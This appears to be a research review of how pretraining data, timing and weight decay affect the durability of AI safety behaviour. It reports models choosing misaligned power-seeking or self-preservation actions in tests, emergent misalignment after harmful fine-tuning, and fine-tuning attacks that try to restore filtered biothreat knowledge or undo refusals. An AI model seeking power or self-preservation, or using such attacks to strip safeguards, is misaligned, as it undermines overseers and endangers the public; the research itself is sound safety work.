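Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a final stage called midtraining. One model received the ordinary data, and a second received data with most discussion of AI removed. The others received the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems that behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

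All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on about four billion tokens (roughly 3,800 steps) followed by DPO. To measure misalignment, the researchers described a situation and asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to an AI seeking power or self-preservation.

In some variants, the researchers added the synthetic documents only during midtraining or only in a short run of continued pretraining afterwards. This run used one billion tokens, about 240 steps at the stated batch size, and half of the tokens were synthetic. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

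| Change to the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned examples in the last 240 steps only | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
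| Misaligned examples in the last 240 steps only | 74% | 43% |

The figures after post-training come from tests with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without the prompt, the unchanged model scored 35% and the model with aligned examples throughout scored 13%. The benefit also extended to 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. On these questions, with the prompt, the unchanged model scored 31% after post-training and the other model scored 7%.

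The effect of pretraining lasted through thousands of steps of SFT, but it didn't depend on the model learning the behaviour first or for the longest time. Adding aligned examples only in the last 240 steps worked about as well as adding them throughout, and used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

The difference between the models may have survived post-training largely because of the data used. Tice and colleagues note that the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their tests concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training that directly addressed those risks might have reduced the difference.

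#### Why more bad examples led to a better result

The model that saw misaligned examples throughout pretraining was the worst of the four main models before post-training, but afterwards it scored 21%, lower (better) than both the unchanged model and the one without AI discussion. Drawing on earlier research into toxic text, Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees many early examples of a bad behaviour learns to represent it clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to target than a behaviour represented only vaguely.

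The late variants complicate this explanation. They saw the same kind of text and showed more misalignment before post-training, but kept much more of it afterwards. If the explanation is right, the model needs either early exposure or far more exposure, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The early model's misalignment had also begun to fall during midtraining, while it was still receiving misaligned examples, and the researchers could not explain why. Each condition had only one pretraining run, so some of this could be chance.

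#### Later training on harmless and harmful data

To test for elasticity, the researchers trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, or about 700 steps at the SFT batch size. The models generally stayed at their post-training level of misalignment and did not return to their pretrained levels, contrary to what Ji and colleagues would predict. But these data contained nothing about how an AI should behave, so they put little direct pressure on the behaviour.

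Narrowly harmful data had a much greater effect. All four main models showed emergent misalignment after LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and no kind of pretraining consistently prevented it. A disposition that survives thousands of steps of ordinary post-training can therefore still be overridden by fine-tuning on a small dataset that opposes it.

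### When safety training enters pretraining

A more direct test of "learned first" keeps the kind of data fixed and varies when it appears. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, did this with models of 1.7 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. They introduced these data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, they trained each model only on safe text.

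With ordinary sampling, the safest base models and instruction-tuned models were those given safety data starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for one epoch on mathematics problems to test how much of this safety remained. On this test, the paper's abstract favours starting the safety data at 20–60% of pretraining, but the caption to the results favours 0% or 20%.

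Introducing safety data from the beginning of pretraining worked best when a search procedure used the model's own predictions of harmful content to discard unsafe continuations. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, which should have given it an advantage in every test. It didn't always produce the best results, which is evidence against a simple rule that what a model learns first lasts longest.

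### Knowledge that a model never learned

Leaving material out of pretraining gives the clearest gain in durability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining data. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and keep those about harmless biology.

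Both main versions of the filter removed every flagged document from the first 500 billion tokens. In the last 50 billion, the strong version again removed them all, while the weak version used the classifier and removed about half as many. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject that had been filtered out of pretraining, for up to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. They ran two attacks with full-weight fine-tuning and two with LoRA. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues describe this resistance as more than ten times what earlier defences had achieved.

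The attack lasted 10,000 steps, but the models may still have learned something during it. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model reached 60% after 126 steps of training on multiple-choice questions, which teach the facts and format of the test far more directly than scientific papers do.

#### Absence and suppression

A second experiment shows how a model that never learned something differs from one that learned it and then had it suppressed. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Some of these models had been treated with circuit breaking, a defence that trains a LoRA to scramble the internal activity produced by harmful text. The protection that circuit breaking provided quickly disappeared, while the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not increase.

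Fine-tuning on data that never mention a suppressed fact can restore it by disrupting whatever blocks it. If the model never learned the fact, the data must supply it, however many steps are run. The number of steps needed to restore suppressed knowledge therefore measures the strength of the block, while the number needed to teach missing knowledge depends mainly on how much the model learns from each batch.

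When pretraining data are filtered, an attacker is limited more by fine-tuning data than by the number of steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand, but that good training data are expensive. The biology texts and related tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. An attacker may not need to train the model at all if the information is easy to find, because the filtered models could still answer questions about a paper placed in the prompt.

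#### Tendencies are harder to leave out

Filtering has been less successful against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained without toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to make harmful by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. Tice and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples.

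A model can also infer what the filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial medical world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes. They treated it as safe to state what a drug does, but harmful to name a drug that would cause a given injury. They pretrained a model of 135 million weights on data with no harmful statements, then taught it to refuse harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the model complied with 43% of the harmful requests, because it could reverse the facts it had learned about side effects.

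Removing all mention of bad outcomes brought compliance close to zero but also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. Li and colleagues had more success by inserting short judgments of whether the preceding text was safe throughout both pretraining and SFT. Compliance after harmless fine-tuning was 2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75%.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

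Longer pretraining can make a model lose more of its knowledge during fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction training to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on three trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to three percentage points worse on some tests.

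The checkpoints also differed in how far the pretraining learning rate had fallen. To remove this difference, the researchers trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in each run. They then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. In both cases, models pretrained on more tokens lost more of their ability to predict pretraining text.

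They explain this with a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But it also gives later noise another direction in which to do damage, which adds cσ to the expected loss, where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. The overall change in the loss after noise is

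cσ − σ² = (c − σ) × σ.

If c is 1, learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 25, and the noise adds only 5. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25, but the noise adds 0.5, so the network would do better after the noise if training had stopped before it learned that feature. This gives some support to the idea that what a model learns first is most robust, but only because the strongest features are learned first. It doesn't support the idea that longer training protects everything the model knows.

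The finding also suggests another explanation for rebound. Ji and colleagues saw fine-tuned behaviour change faster in models with more pretraining, and greater sensitivity to any change in the weights would produce the same result. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning also damaged pretrained ability, which should be the hardest to remove according to the elasticity account. They did not see the drop in final performance in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to three trillion tokens, so it may start later in larger models or depend on the fine-tuning task.

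### Weight decay and later trainability

Weight decay has little time to act during a typical fine-tuning run, but pretraining is long enough for it to matter. Tice and colleagues pretrained for about 119,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. At that rate, the usual weight decay coefficient of 0.1 acts over about 33,000 steps.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different weight decay coefficients and then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Plasticity here means how well a model performs on a new task after training on it. Models pretrained with more weight decay than usual generally did better. The best coefficient for reasoning tasks was 1.0 when pretraining used 20 tokens per weight, and 0.3 when it used 140.

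Some of these models had a higher loss before fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per weight, for example, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71, but the model performed noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Higher weight decay also made the models' internal representations easier to separate with a simple classifier and reduced overfitting to the pretraining data.

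The advantage of weight decay held across several fine-tuning learning rates, so a badly matched learning rate is unlikely to explain it. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and a smaller weight norm might make a model easier to change. But weight decay also changed what the models had learned, and the study did not isolate the effect of the norm.

Safety training, one of the 12 tasks, also benefited from higher weight decay. Han and colleagues measured the final result but did not count the steps needed to reach it. They did not test whether the safety behaviour survived further training, and a model that learns safe behaviour more readily might also lose it more readily.

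### Size and cost

Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU hours, which they estimate cost $35,000, so they did only one run per condition and used models far weaker than current ones. They trained on 550 billion tokens, about a tenth to a hundredth of what developers normally use. Effects that depend on the length of pretraining, such as the fragility in OLMo-1B, could be quite different at full scale.

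Adding material late takes much less compute. The 240-step variants used about 0.2% as many tokens as a full run, so a laboratory could try several random seeds and learning rates, and could test the models often enough to count the steps to a threshold. But a model that learns a behaviour in the last 240 steps is close to an ordinary model organism. To find out whether learning a behaviour early in itself makes it harder to remove, researchers would need full pretraining runs that add the same amount of the same text at different times.
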